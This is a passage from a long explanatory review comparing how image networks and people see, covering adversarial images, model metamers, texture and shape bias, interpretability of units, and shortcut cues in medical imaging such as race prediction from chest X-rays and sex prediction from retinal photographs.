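Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can work out which label a network gave to a strange picture. In seven of their eight online experiments, participants guessed the answer "a machine" had given, and in the other they said what the picture looked like to them. Each picture stayed on the screen until the participant answered.

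People could easily see that something was odd about most of these pictures, so they were not adversarial examples in the strict sense. Many were abstract patterns that other researchers had evolved by computer until a network labelled them "bagel" or "pinwheel". Others looked like television static, or were photographs with a patch of noise in one corner.

| Pictures | Number of choices | Average agreement with the network | Guessing |
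|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns: network's label or a random one | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns: network's first or second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns: all labels (two experiments) | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Solid objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 60% | 50% |

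Most of these averages come from a critical reanalysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* Zhou and Firestone had emphasised the share of participants who beat chance, often close to 90%. Dujmović and colleagues pointed out that with 48 labels, two matches in 48 pictures were enough to beat chance. None of the 335 participants in those two experiments agreed with the network on as many as half of the pictures.

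How often people agreed with a network also depended on which wrong labels they were offered. Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten pictures with four labels each, including a fluorescent orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano". When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. When the wrong labels also suited the picture, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for the orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%. The network had chosen its label from 1,000 options with more than 99% confidence. People were apparently using colours and simple shapes to rule out unlikely labels, which doesn't require recognising the patterns that led the network to its label.

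Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people could decipher faint perturbations spread over a whole photograph, such as the well-known one that makes a network label a panda "gibbon". The 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues measured is above chance but mostly supports their doubt.

### Pictures that only a network recognises

Adversarial examples show that a network can respond to differences that hardly matter to people. A network can also ignore differences that people find obvious. In the toy task with 1,000 weak pixels, the classifier uses only an average of those pixels, so it gives the same output for any two pictures with the same average, even if one is pure noise.

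In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such pictures in real networks. They named the pictures model metamers, after the physically different mixtures of light that people see as the same colour. To make one, they adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen layer, much as Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt their photographs. The later layers depend only on that layer, so they also respond in nearly the same way, and the network gives the adjusted noise the photograph's label.

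People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, where chance accuracy was about 6%. They recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last layers. This held for all ten standard image networks in the main tests. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech networks, whose metamers from late layers sounded like noise.

Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise. Much of the mismatch between networks and people is therefore specific to each network, rather than evidence of a pattern in photographs that people miss. In this respect, unrecognisable metamers are more like Nakkiran's bugs than the shared patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found.

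Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, though never as easy as ordinary photographs. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how robust a network was and how recognisable its metamers were.

Metamers made from noise show that a late layer can discard almost everything a person would need to recognise an object. Because these images are unlike anything in a photo collection, they do not show what the network uses on ordinary photographs.

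### Texture, shape and small parts

A more familiar explanation of the gap is that networks rely on texture and people on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons.

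When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, did so 22.1% of the time, and three other networks scored between 17% and 43%. ResNet-50 could learn to use shape, but ordinary training did little to require this. After training on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, it matched the shape 81% of the time.

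In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Tom Burgert and colleagues raised three objections to the experiment. The "texture" also contained colours and bits of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave it an advantage with networks that add up evidence from the whole picture. The icons were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to choose by shape.

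They tested people and networks by weakening one cue at a time instead of making two cues compete. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the squares. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, while a six-by-six grid also breaks up small parts. In separate tests, they smoothed away fine texture and removed colour. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose from written names. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original pictures.

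| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic network lost the most accuracy when the small parts were broken up, which suggests that it relied more on local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel, than on texture. But it also lost about ten times as much accuracy as people did when texture was smoothed, so the older finding was not entirely wrong. Both tests have flaws. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling creates artificial edges between the squares, which could lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

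How much a network relies on each cue also depends on the task. In the same study, networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

People can see ears, wheels and fur, so this difference is largely about how much weight people and networks give to visible cues. It explains little of the mismatch found with metamers. Feather and colleagues found that metamers from two networks trained on repainted photographs were just as hard for people to recognise as those from ordinary networks.

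### When accuracy and agreement parted

For much of the 2010s, networks that classified objects more accurately also tended to be better at predicting human judgements and the activity of monkeys' brain cells. Many researchers hoped that engineering progress would also produce good models of human vision.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, found that networks were no longer becoming more like people as they improved. They used maps from an online game in which players marked the parts of a photograph that they thought mattered for recognising the object. For each of 84 networks, they mapped how strongly each pixel affected the network's score. They measured how well the network's maps agreed with the players' maps, on a scale where 100% is the agreement between two groups of people.

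The best match, from the network DenseNet121, was only 38%. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of photographs correctly, but its match with people was 22%, no better than that of a network with 63% accuracy. People concentrated on animals' faces and on the working parts of tools, such as the spade of a shovel, while networks gave more weight to the surroundings. Only 42 of the 84 networks beat a crude control. The control used the average of all the human maps for every photograph, so it mostly marked the centre.

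Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, reported a similar reversal in how well networks predict brain responses. Researchers measure this by finding the weighted mix of a network's activations that best predicts how brain cells respond to pictures. For cells in a part of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects, predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. The best networks at that point explained about half of the variation in the cells' responses, and more accurate networks did worse. In a separate comparison, EVA-02, a 2023 network with better than human accuracy, predicted the cells' responses about as well as MobileNetV3, from 2019.

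This trade-off can be avoided. Fel and colleagues retrained four kinds of network with an extra penalty when their maps of important image regions differed from people's. The retrained networks matched people better and were also more accurate than the same designs trained only to classify. Linsley and colleagues report that this training also improved predictions of brain activity. Because the training teaches networks to use the regions that people choose, it cannot show whether the patterns they used before were useful.

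### What newer work changes

Both measures are weaker evidence than they seemed. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained a set of networks to predict how authentic people would find computer-generated images. Several predicted the ratings almost as well as the noise in them allowed, but maps meant to show which image regions they relied on agreed only weakly across network designs. Two networks can evidently match human judgements equally well while seeming to use different cues. Either the cues really differ or the maps do not identify them reliably. If the maps are unreliable, the evidence from Fel and colleagues' maps is also weaker.

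Flexible fitting can hide differences in the same way. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgements of which picture was the odd one out. They then used each fitted network in turn to simulate the human answers. Even with millions of simulated answers, their method identified the network that had produced them less than 80% of the time. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that very different networks predicted human brain scans almost equally well. V-JEPA 2, a 2025 family of networks that learn from video without labels, scored highest, which does not fit a general decline.

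The direction of the trend also depends on the kind of network. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compared networks' reactions to unnatural pictures with people's. Among 25 image and video generators, larger ones agreed with people more. The correlation between size and agreement was 0.63 for faces with upside-down eyes and mouths (the Thatcher illusion) and 0.80 for faulty lighting. For 12 networks that only analyse images, the correlations were 0.38 and −0.11. But size may not be the cause. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) warns that comparisons between generators and classifiers usually mix differences in training goal, design, data and scale.

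People and networks differ even on the simpler measure of which pictures they get wrong. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) tested both on distorted photographs. One person's mistakes predicted another person's better than almost any network's mistakes did.

The reversal that Fel, Linsley and Serre described is therefore best read as a finding about image classifiers. As these classifiers became more accurate, their agreement with people stopped improving and, on several measures, fell. The newer results do not support extending this finding to all large networks, but they also give no reason to expect that scale alone will close the gap.

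### Does scale make single units easier to read?

A network could respond to pictures much as people do and still have parts that people can't interpret. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could interpret individual units, meaning single neurons or filters. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine image networks. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

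When the examples were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, compared with 50% for guessing. They did slightly worse with units from ConvNeXt, which has 89 million adjustable weights, than with units from GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest network, which has 6.8 million. Training networks on 400 million pictures instead of about one million did not help either.

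Even 80% accuracy overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's response. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply. With computer-generated examples, it fell nearly to chance. The test also depends on each feature having its own unit, whereas superposition would spread features across many units, so it cannot show whether larger networks contain more readable features in combinations of units.

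*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) revisited the question with newer, general-purpose image networks. It found no significant link between how interpretable a network's features were and how well the image regions it relied on matched those that people attend to. The correlations were between 0.14 and 0.30, and the p-values imply a sample of only about six networks, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Features were easier to understand in networks that grouped pictures into the same broad categories as people do, but not in networks that agreed with people only on fine visual detail.

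## When is a hidden medical cue a shortcut?

Networks trained on medical scans can predict things about patients that radiologists cannot read from the same scans. A hospital might want to use such a prediction even if nobody can see the pattern behind it, but the hospital would first need to know whether the pattern comes from the patient's body or from the way staff took, processed and labelled the scans.

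### New patients and new hospitals

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a small network trained to tell stars from moons to show how a shortcut fails when conditions change. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in one of the other two. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement but could only guess when position no longer predicted the shape. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the right cue rather than position, so position was a shortcut only because people wanted the network to use shape.

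One network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly poorly in X-rays from others. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

A network can predict pneumonia better than chance by detecting only which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 X-rays each, and 40% of patients have pneumonia at the first but only 10% at the second. The network gives all X-rays from the first hospital the same high score and all those from the second the same low score. The first hospital supplies 80% of the sick patients and 40% of the healthy ones, so a random sick patient outscores a random healthy one 48% of the time and ties 44% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.70.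 It would be 0.70 again on held-out patients from the same two hospitals, but 0.50 on patients from just one of them.

The test for a shortcut is whether the cue still predicts the outcome when the site, scanner or population changes, but this test can mislead. A real sign of disease could fail it because a blurrier scanner hides the sign, and a shortcut could pass if it is also present at the new hospital. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that networks built like those in the early COVID-19 studies owed most of their performance to shortcuts, and warned that some shortcuts also work on outside data.

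### Beer drinkers' knees

Brandon Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, a US hospital group, deliberately trained networks to make predictions with no medical basis. Their study, *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), used more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a US research collection, according to Medical Economics (2024). The networks had to predict from the X-ray alone whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

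A network that predicts from a knee X-ray whether someone eats beans is probably relying on a confounder, such as the X-ray equipment, rather than on an effect of beans on the knee. If clinics in different regions use different machines and serve people with different diets, a network that recognises the machine has some information about the patient's diet. Beer drinking may also be correlated with sex or body weight, which could show in a knee X-ray.

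Hill and colleagues had little success removing such cues. When they took away information about the clinic or the machine's manufacturer, the networks used other patterns instead, as Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* describes. Ruling out one confounder, or even several, is therefore weak evidence that none is left.

### Race in a chest X-ray

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They treat race as a social category rather than a biological one, which makes it more surprising that X-rays reveal it. Radiologists had generally assumed that X-rays did not reveal race. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later compared a large chest X-ray model with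 radiologists, and found that the model contained significantly more information about race than the radiologists could read from the images.

The main data were about 680,000 chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, Stanford in California and Emory in Atlanta. AUCs were between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on patients from the other two, even though the share of Black patients ranged from 5% at Stanford to 47% at Emory. Networks trained on chest CT scans had AUCs of 0.96 on the original collection and 0.87 and 0.90 on two others. For mammograms the AUC was 0.81.

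The cue therefore still works at a new site. Gichoya and colleagues then gave simpler models facts from the patients' records to see whether something familiar explained the cue.

| Information available to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnostic labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
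| Breast tissue density | 0.54 |
| Breast tissue density and age | 0.61 |

The image networks also remained accurate among patients who were alike in these respects. AUCs were 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar body-mass indexes, and 0.91 to 0.95 among those whose X-rays showed no disease. Clipping the brightest parts of the images, to hide differences in bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95.

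One result fits less well. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. Balancing the data may have left the network with fewer pictures to learn from, but disease could also matter more than the diagnostic labels suggest.

In their summary, Gichoya and colleagues state that proxies for race do not explain the result. Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that none of the proxies they tried is enough to explain it as hospitals record them. Body-mass index, for example, is a single number that leaves out where the weight is, which an X-ray shows.

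Degrading the pictures did not isolate the cue either. Some networks received only the fine detail and still predicted race well, even after filtering so heavy that the team's radiologists could not tell the pictures were X-rays. Others received only the broad areas of light and dark, and did well until the blurring became severe. AUCs stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels and were better than chance even at 4 by 4. When the researchers divided the picture into nine squares, removing any one made little difference, and in most cases one square alone worked almost as well as the whole picture.

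This signal seems to be spread across the image, like the one in the toy example with 1,000 weak pixels. A difference in body tissue might produce such a pattern, but so might a difference in exposure or contrast, which changes the whole image.

### Weaker signals in heart scans

In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) got a very different result with echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained a network on 99,909 videos from Stanford. Its AUCs for predicting race were 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. A network trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart scored only 0.54 to 0.60 on that hospital's own patients.

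Duffy and colleagues concluded that race prediction did not generalise well between hospitals, while sex prediction did. But the AUC for sex fell from 0.93 to 0.85, at least as large a drop as for any racial group. The difference is that the race signal was already weak at Stanford, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74, about as strong as the beer signal in knees. The AUC measures how often a network ranks patients correctly, whatever the reason, so we cannot use it to tell a discovery from a confounder.

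To test whether a confounder could be responsible, the researchers built training sets in which race was correlated with sex to varying degrees. These ranged from a set in which men made up half of both the White and the non-White patients to one in which all the White patients were men and all the others were women. The AUC for race rose with the imbalance and approached 0.84, the network's AUC for sex. Tying race to age had a similar effect. In the reverse experiment, changing the racial mix barely affected predictions of sex or age. A simple model that used only the patients' other diagnoses predicted race with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the network trained at Cedars-Sinai did from the videos.

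A network will evidently use sex as a stand-in for race when the training data allow it. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in chest X-rays by changing the mix of test patients. A network trained on Stanford X-rays identified race in Boston patients with an AUC of about 0.93. The AUC fell to about 0.87 when every White patient in the test set was a woman and every other patient a man, and to about 0.85 with a similar split by age. These figures are evidence against sex or age being the main source of the signal, although Bachina and colleagues suggest that it may come mainly from confounders. White patients in the Stanford collection were slightly more often men, so a network that relied mainly on sex would have got most of the test set split by sex wrong.

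### How staff take the picture

Machine settings are a more promising explanation. William Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links part of the race signal to how staff take and process the picture. Correcting for these factors also made diagnostic networks less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. In describing Lotter's work, Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) singles out the view, which is whether the beam passes through the chest from the front or from the back. The choice often depends on whether the patient is well enough to stand.

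J. L. Burns and colleagues predicted race from a count of how many pixels in a chest X-ray had each shade of grey. The count leaves out where the pixels were, so it doesn't show the shape of the ribs, lungs or heart. The result fits an explanation based on exposure or contrast, although a patient's build would also affect the shades.

*RadDiff* (2026) presents a program that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. When it compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, the differences it described had more to do with the circumstances in which staff took the images than with anatomy. The paper concludes that non-biological confounders are largely responsible for race prediction. That conclusion goes too far, because the program can find only differences that can be put into words, and would probably miss a faint anatomical pattern spread over the whole chest.

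Gichoya and colleagues had already found that race prediction held up when all the training images came from one type of machine or one hospital. This rules out a simple difference between machines as the explanation, but staff can use different settings and views on the same machine. The way images are taken probably accounts for a good part of the signal, but the evidence does not show that it accounts for all of it.

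### Information that a network holds but may not use

The networks described so far were trained to predict race. For patients, it matters more whether a network trained to find disease uses race as a shortcut. Gichoya and colleagues froze the weights of a disease network and trained a new final layer to predict race from its activations. The new layer could predict race, and they concluded that disease networks risk relying on it.

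Glocker, Jones and colleagues repeated this test with networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays (*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, 2023). The table gives the results for the Stanford collection.

| Network supplying the activations | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Disease network, trained on all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
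| Disease network, trained only on White patients | 0.77–0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77–0.79 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.67–0.75 |

A network trained only on everyday photographs cannot have learned to extract race from X-rays, yet its activations predict race about as well as the disease network's do. Being able to predict race from a network's activations therefore shows that the information survives the network's processing, but not that the final layer uses it to predict disease.

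Glocker and colleagues therefore also examined the networks' errors, including how often a network wrongly labelled a sick patient "no finding". With a cut-off that produced this error for 20% of sick patients overall, the rate for Black patients in Boston was 25%. It fell to 21% when the researchers resampled the test patients so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease rates, so most of the gap had come from differences between the groups of patients.

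A gap in detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained. In the matched Stanford test set, the network found 72% of cases in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients. One possible cause is that the network used race. Another is that doctors had misdiagnosed some groups more often, which would make some of the labels wrong, and resampling cannot correct wrong labels.

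A 2024 study by Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang and colleagues makes the worry harder to dismiss. They found that the networks best at predicting demographic traits were also the worst at diagnosing certain groups, as Inside Precision Medicine reported. This is a correlation between networks, and both tendencies could have a common cause, such as closer fitting to the quirks of one hospital's data. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Zhang advises hospitals with enough data to train networks on their own patients. That would help if a shortcut works at the hospital where the network was trained and fails elsewhere, but the network would still use the shortcut.

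Such differences may not show up in AUCs. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 299 chest X-ray models on patients from Boston and Stanford, and found no significant racial difference in AUC for any of them. False-positive rates differed significantly by race for 259 of the models in Boston and 140 at Stanford. A network can rank the patients within each group equally well but give one group higher scores, so that a shared cut-off produces more false positives in that group. Removing demographic terms from the reports used to train some of the models made little difference. Of the 26 models trained without those terms, 25 still had a significant gap in false positives, as did all 26 trained on reports that named the patient's race, sex and age.

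Sutariya and Petersen changed the images instead, training disease networks on Boston X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs and testing them on Stanford patients. The AUC for reading race from the activations fell from 0.62 to 0.59, while the average AUC for diagnosis stayed at 0.74. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered the race AUC further, to 0.57, but also lowered the diagnosis AUC to 0.70. On Boston patients, neither method changed the race AUC much. Some of the race information evidently lies outside the lungs, but the race AUCs still measure what the activations contain, the limitation that Glocker and colleagues identified.

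### Finding the cue itself

Geirhos and colleagues recommend assuming that a model uses a shortcut until that simpler explanation has been ruled out. They borrow the rule from animal psychology and illustrate it with rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Researchers can test for a shortcut by giving a model only information that should be useless for the task, such as a chest X-ray with the lungs covered, and checking whether it still succeeds. *Mask of Truth* tested networks on partly covered medical images and found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays.

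The method can miss a shortcut that lies in the same place as the disease. For glaucoma, an eye disease, *Mask of Truth* found no sign of a shortcut in the AUCs, but cautioned that this does not rule one out. A heat map has the same weakness, because it can highlight the correct part of the eye even if the network is using the wrong feature there.

Visible shortcuts are easier to check. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites networks that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung, although doctors insert a drain to treat the condition. Anyone who knows this can test the network on patients who do not yet have a drain. With an illegible cue, researchers first have to find something they can vary, such as contrast or the angle of the beam, then change only that and see whether the prediction changes. The same applies to signs of sex in the retina and to a pattern in fatty tissue that a network found near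 tumours. A high AUC is a good reason to look for such a cue, but only an experiment of this kind can show what the cue is.

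## Have people ever learned to see a feature that a network found first?

Researchers must identify a possible cue before they can vary it, and several teams have looked for cues in much the same way. They isolate the network's signal from the rest of the picture, then exaggerate it or group the image regions that carry it. People name what they see in the result, and the researchers test whether others can recognise it too. The method has worked well with slides of bowel cancer, and less well with police mug shots and photographs of the eye.

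### A patient's sex in the back of the eye

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues trained a network to predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its AUC was 0.97. Doctors had been examining retinas since the mid-1800s and knew of no difference that would let them tell a patient's sex. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) lists explanations that ophthalmologists suggested, from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. Poplin's heat maps highlighted only the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, and the optic disc, where the nerve and blood vessels meet the eye.

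The signal carries over to another hospital. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. On later photographs from the same study, its AUC was 0.93 and its accuracy 86.5%. On 252 photographs from Moorfields, a London eye hospital that used a different camera model, accuracy fell to 78.6%.

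Most of this drop came from patients with disease at the fovea, so although such drops can be a sign of a shortcut, this one may not be. The network was correct for 69.4% of these patients. For patients with healthy foveas it was correct 85.4% of the time, almost as often as before. Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea is important for the prediction. That is plausible, but foveal disease often comes with damage elsewhere in the retina, and the network had learned mostly from healthy eyes.

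The network was still right 77% of the time on 714 photographs that were too poor for specialists to grade. Some of the signal remains when the structures that doctors look for are hard to see, as it does when networks predict race from degraded X-rays.

### Measuring what has a name

Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues measured properties that ophthalmologists could already name, such as the angles of the blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the retina around it. A weighted sum of these measurements predicted the sex of young adults with an AUC of 0.78. Women's retinas tended to be greener and bluer, with a more oval disc and an upper artery that ran closer to the fovea.

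Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, applied the method to 109 schoolchildren photographed every year with the same type of camera. The AUC was 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. The sample is small, but the rise around the start of puberty suggests that the measurements reflect the body rather than the equipment. Even at 11.5, only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and the two groups overlapped on all five. Yamashita and colleagues argue that many small differences add up, as the thousand weak pixels did in the toy example.

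Part of the gap between 0.97 and 0.78 may come from differences in the data rather than from signal that nobody can name. The network learned from 1.8 million photographs of people with an average age of 54, while the measurements came from about 110 Japanese adults with an average age of 26. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) also shows that networks do much worse when trained on less data.

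| Predictor | Photographs for training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network, Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | 0.97 |
| Network, Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | 0.93 |
| Network, healthy eyes, earlier study by Delavari's group | 3,306 | 0.73 |
| Network, diabetic eyes, Delavari and colleagues | 2,071 | 0.72 |
| Named measurements, adults over 40 | 1,653 | 0.80 |
| Named measurements, young adults | about 110 | 0.78 |

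With a few thousand photographs, networks did no better than the named measurements did with about 110. The measurements have an advantage because people have already chosen what to measure, whereas a network has to find the useful patterns itself.

The result for adults over 40 still suggests that part of the gap is real. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 measurements from 1,653 healthy eyes gave an AUC of 0.80. The participants were about as old as those in Poplin's study. The AUC was barely higher than in the study of young adults, even with 15 times as many eyes. More data alone would probably not close the gap, and the researchers acknowledge that their measurements may miss some differences between the sexes.

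A fair comparison would test both methods on the same photographs and calculate how much of the network's score the measurements explain. Even identical AUCs would not show that the two methods use the same cues.

### Teaching the difference to people

Dieck and colleagues looked for the cue in their own network, which was 82.9% accurate, and then tried to teach it to people. One idea was that women's retinas might have a distinctive pattern because each cell uses only one of its two X chromosomes. The researchers tested this on retinal photographs of 36 people with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome and so could not have the pattern. The network classified 33 of them as female, so the researchers rejected the idea.

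They then covered small parts of each photograph with a grey square and recorded how the network's score changed. In 80% of 120 photographs, covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect. Differences in the size and position of the disc and fovea did not separate the sexes well. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and with a high score, the researchers noticed that the angles between blood vessels differed between the sexes. They chose to teach the angle that was easiest to judge, which is between two veins on the side of the disc nearest the nose. This angle tends to be narrower in women.

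In an online quiz, 210 people read a tutorial, practised on 50 photographs with feedback and then classified 50 more. They averaged 54% correct, significantly better than guessing but far below the network's 82.9%. Pooling everyone's answers raised accuracy to 58%. Ophthalmologists did no better than the other participants.

The best participants scored around 70%, but this is weak evidence that anyone learned the skill well. If 210 people had guessed at random on 50 photographs each, there would have been about an even chance of at least one scoring 70% or more. Some participants also took the test several times, which gave them more chances to score well by luck.

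Dieck and colleagues found no significant link between the network's confidence in the correct answer for a photograph and how often people classified that photograph correctly. People had learned a real difference between the sexes, but it was at most a small part of what the network used.

Researchers have not yet identified the remaining features from heat maps. Delavari and colleagues trained networks to predict sex from retinal photographs of patients with diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar control and severity of disease. The AUC was 0.72, or 0.75 for a network first trained to predict sex from healthy eyes.

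The heat maps highlighted the macula, the area around the fovea, in women, and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. In healthy eyes, the group had found that the maps highlighted much the same structures in both sexes. The researchers suggest that women with diabetes may be at greater risk of swelling in the macula, and men of abnormal vessel growth. This is only a hypothesis, because the maps do not show which lesion or vessel matters. Their earlier work on healthy eyes did identify several retinal markers that differ between the sexes, although ophthalmologists in that study could not tell a patient's sex better than chance.

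### Tumour cells beside fat

The clearest success is in bowel cancer. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict from microscope slides whether patients would die of their cancer (*Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*). They trained it on patients' outcomes, without marking which parts of a tumour were dangerous. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.70 and 0.69 on two held-out groups of patients from the same Austrian hospital.

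To find out what the network was using, the researchers first tried to predict its scores from nine facts in the patients' records, such as how deep the tumour had grown and whether it had reached the lymph nodes. These facts explained only 18% of the variance in the scores, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average and 100% is a perfect prediction.

They then cut the slides into small patches and sorted the patches into 200 clusters, using a second network that measures how alike two images look. For each patient, they calculated how much of the tumour tissue belonged to each cluster and used these amounts to predict the first network's score. Together, the 200 clusters explained 73% of the variance in that score in one group of patients and 80% in the other. Ten of the clusters alone explained 57% and 61%, and three pathologists described those ten in words.

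Patches in one cluster showed small clumps of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to a lot of fat, which Wulczyn and colleagues named the tumour-adipose feature. The network's scores for single patches averaged 2.76 in this cluster and 0.97 in the next-highest. The amount of this feature in a patient's slides predicted survival with an AUC of 0.66 in one group and 0.68 in the other, nearly as well as the whole network. It also predicted survival among patients whose tumours had grown to the same depth in the bowel wall, so it was not just a sign of tumour depth.

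People learned to recognise the feature easily. When five people sorted 200 patches by whether they contained it, the two pathologists were right 87.0% and 90.5% of the time, and the three others scored between 90.0% and 95.5%. L'Imperio and colleagues (2023) then tested whether pathologists could use the feature to assess patients. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pathologists learned to score it, found it in 46% of colon cancers and confirmed that it was linked to poor survival. Their agreement on which tumours it was widespread in had a kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

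Clustering can reveal dubious cues as well as useful ones, and one of the ten clusters may have been an artefact. The pathologists described it as mostly out-of-focus tissue, and in one group of patients the network gave significantly lower risk scores when there was more of it. Blur itself should not lower a patient's risk, but the tissue in those patches also tended to be less aggressive, which could explain the lower scores.

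### A sign that pathologists found for themselves

Pathologists in Germany noticed a sign very similar to the tumour-adipose feature without using a network. They called it SARIFA, short for Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas. *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer* (Mikhaleva, Martynova and colleagues, 2026) dates the first description of SARIFA to 2021, the same year the tumour-adipose feature appeared. A tumour has the sign if, at its advancing edge, at least one tumour gland or five tumour cells directly touch fat cells, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between.

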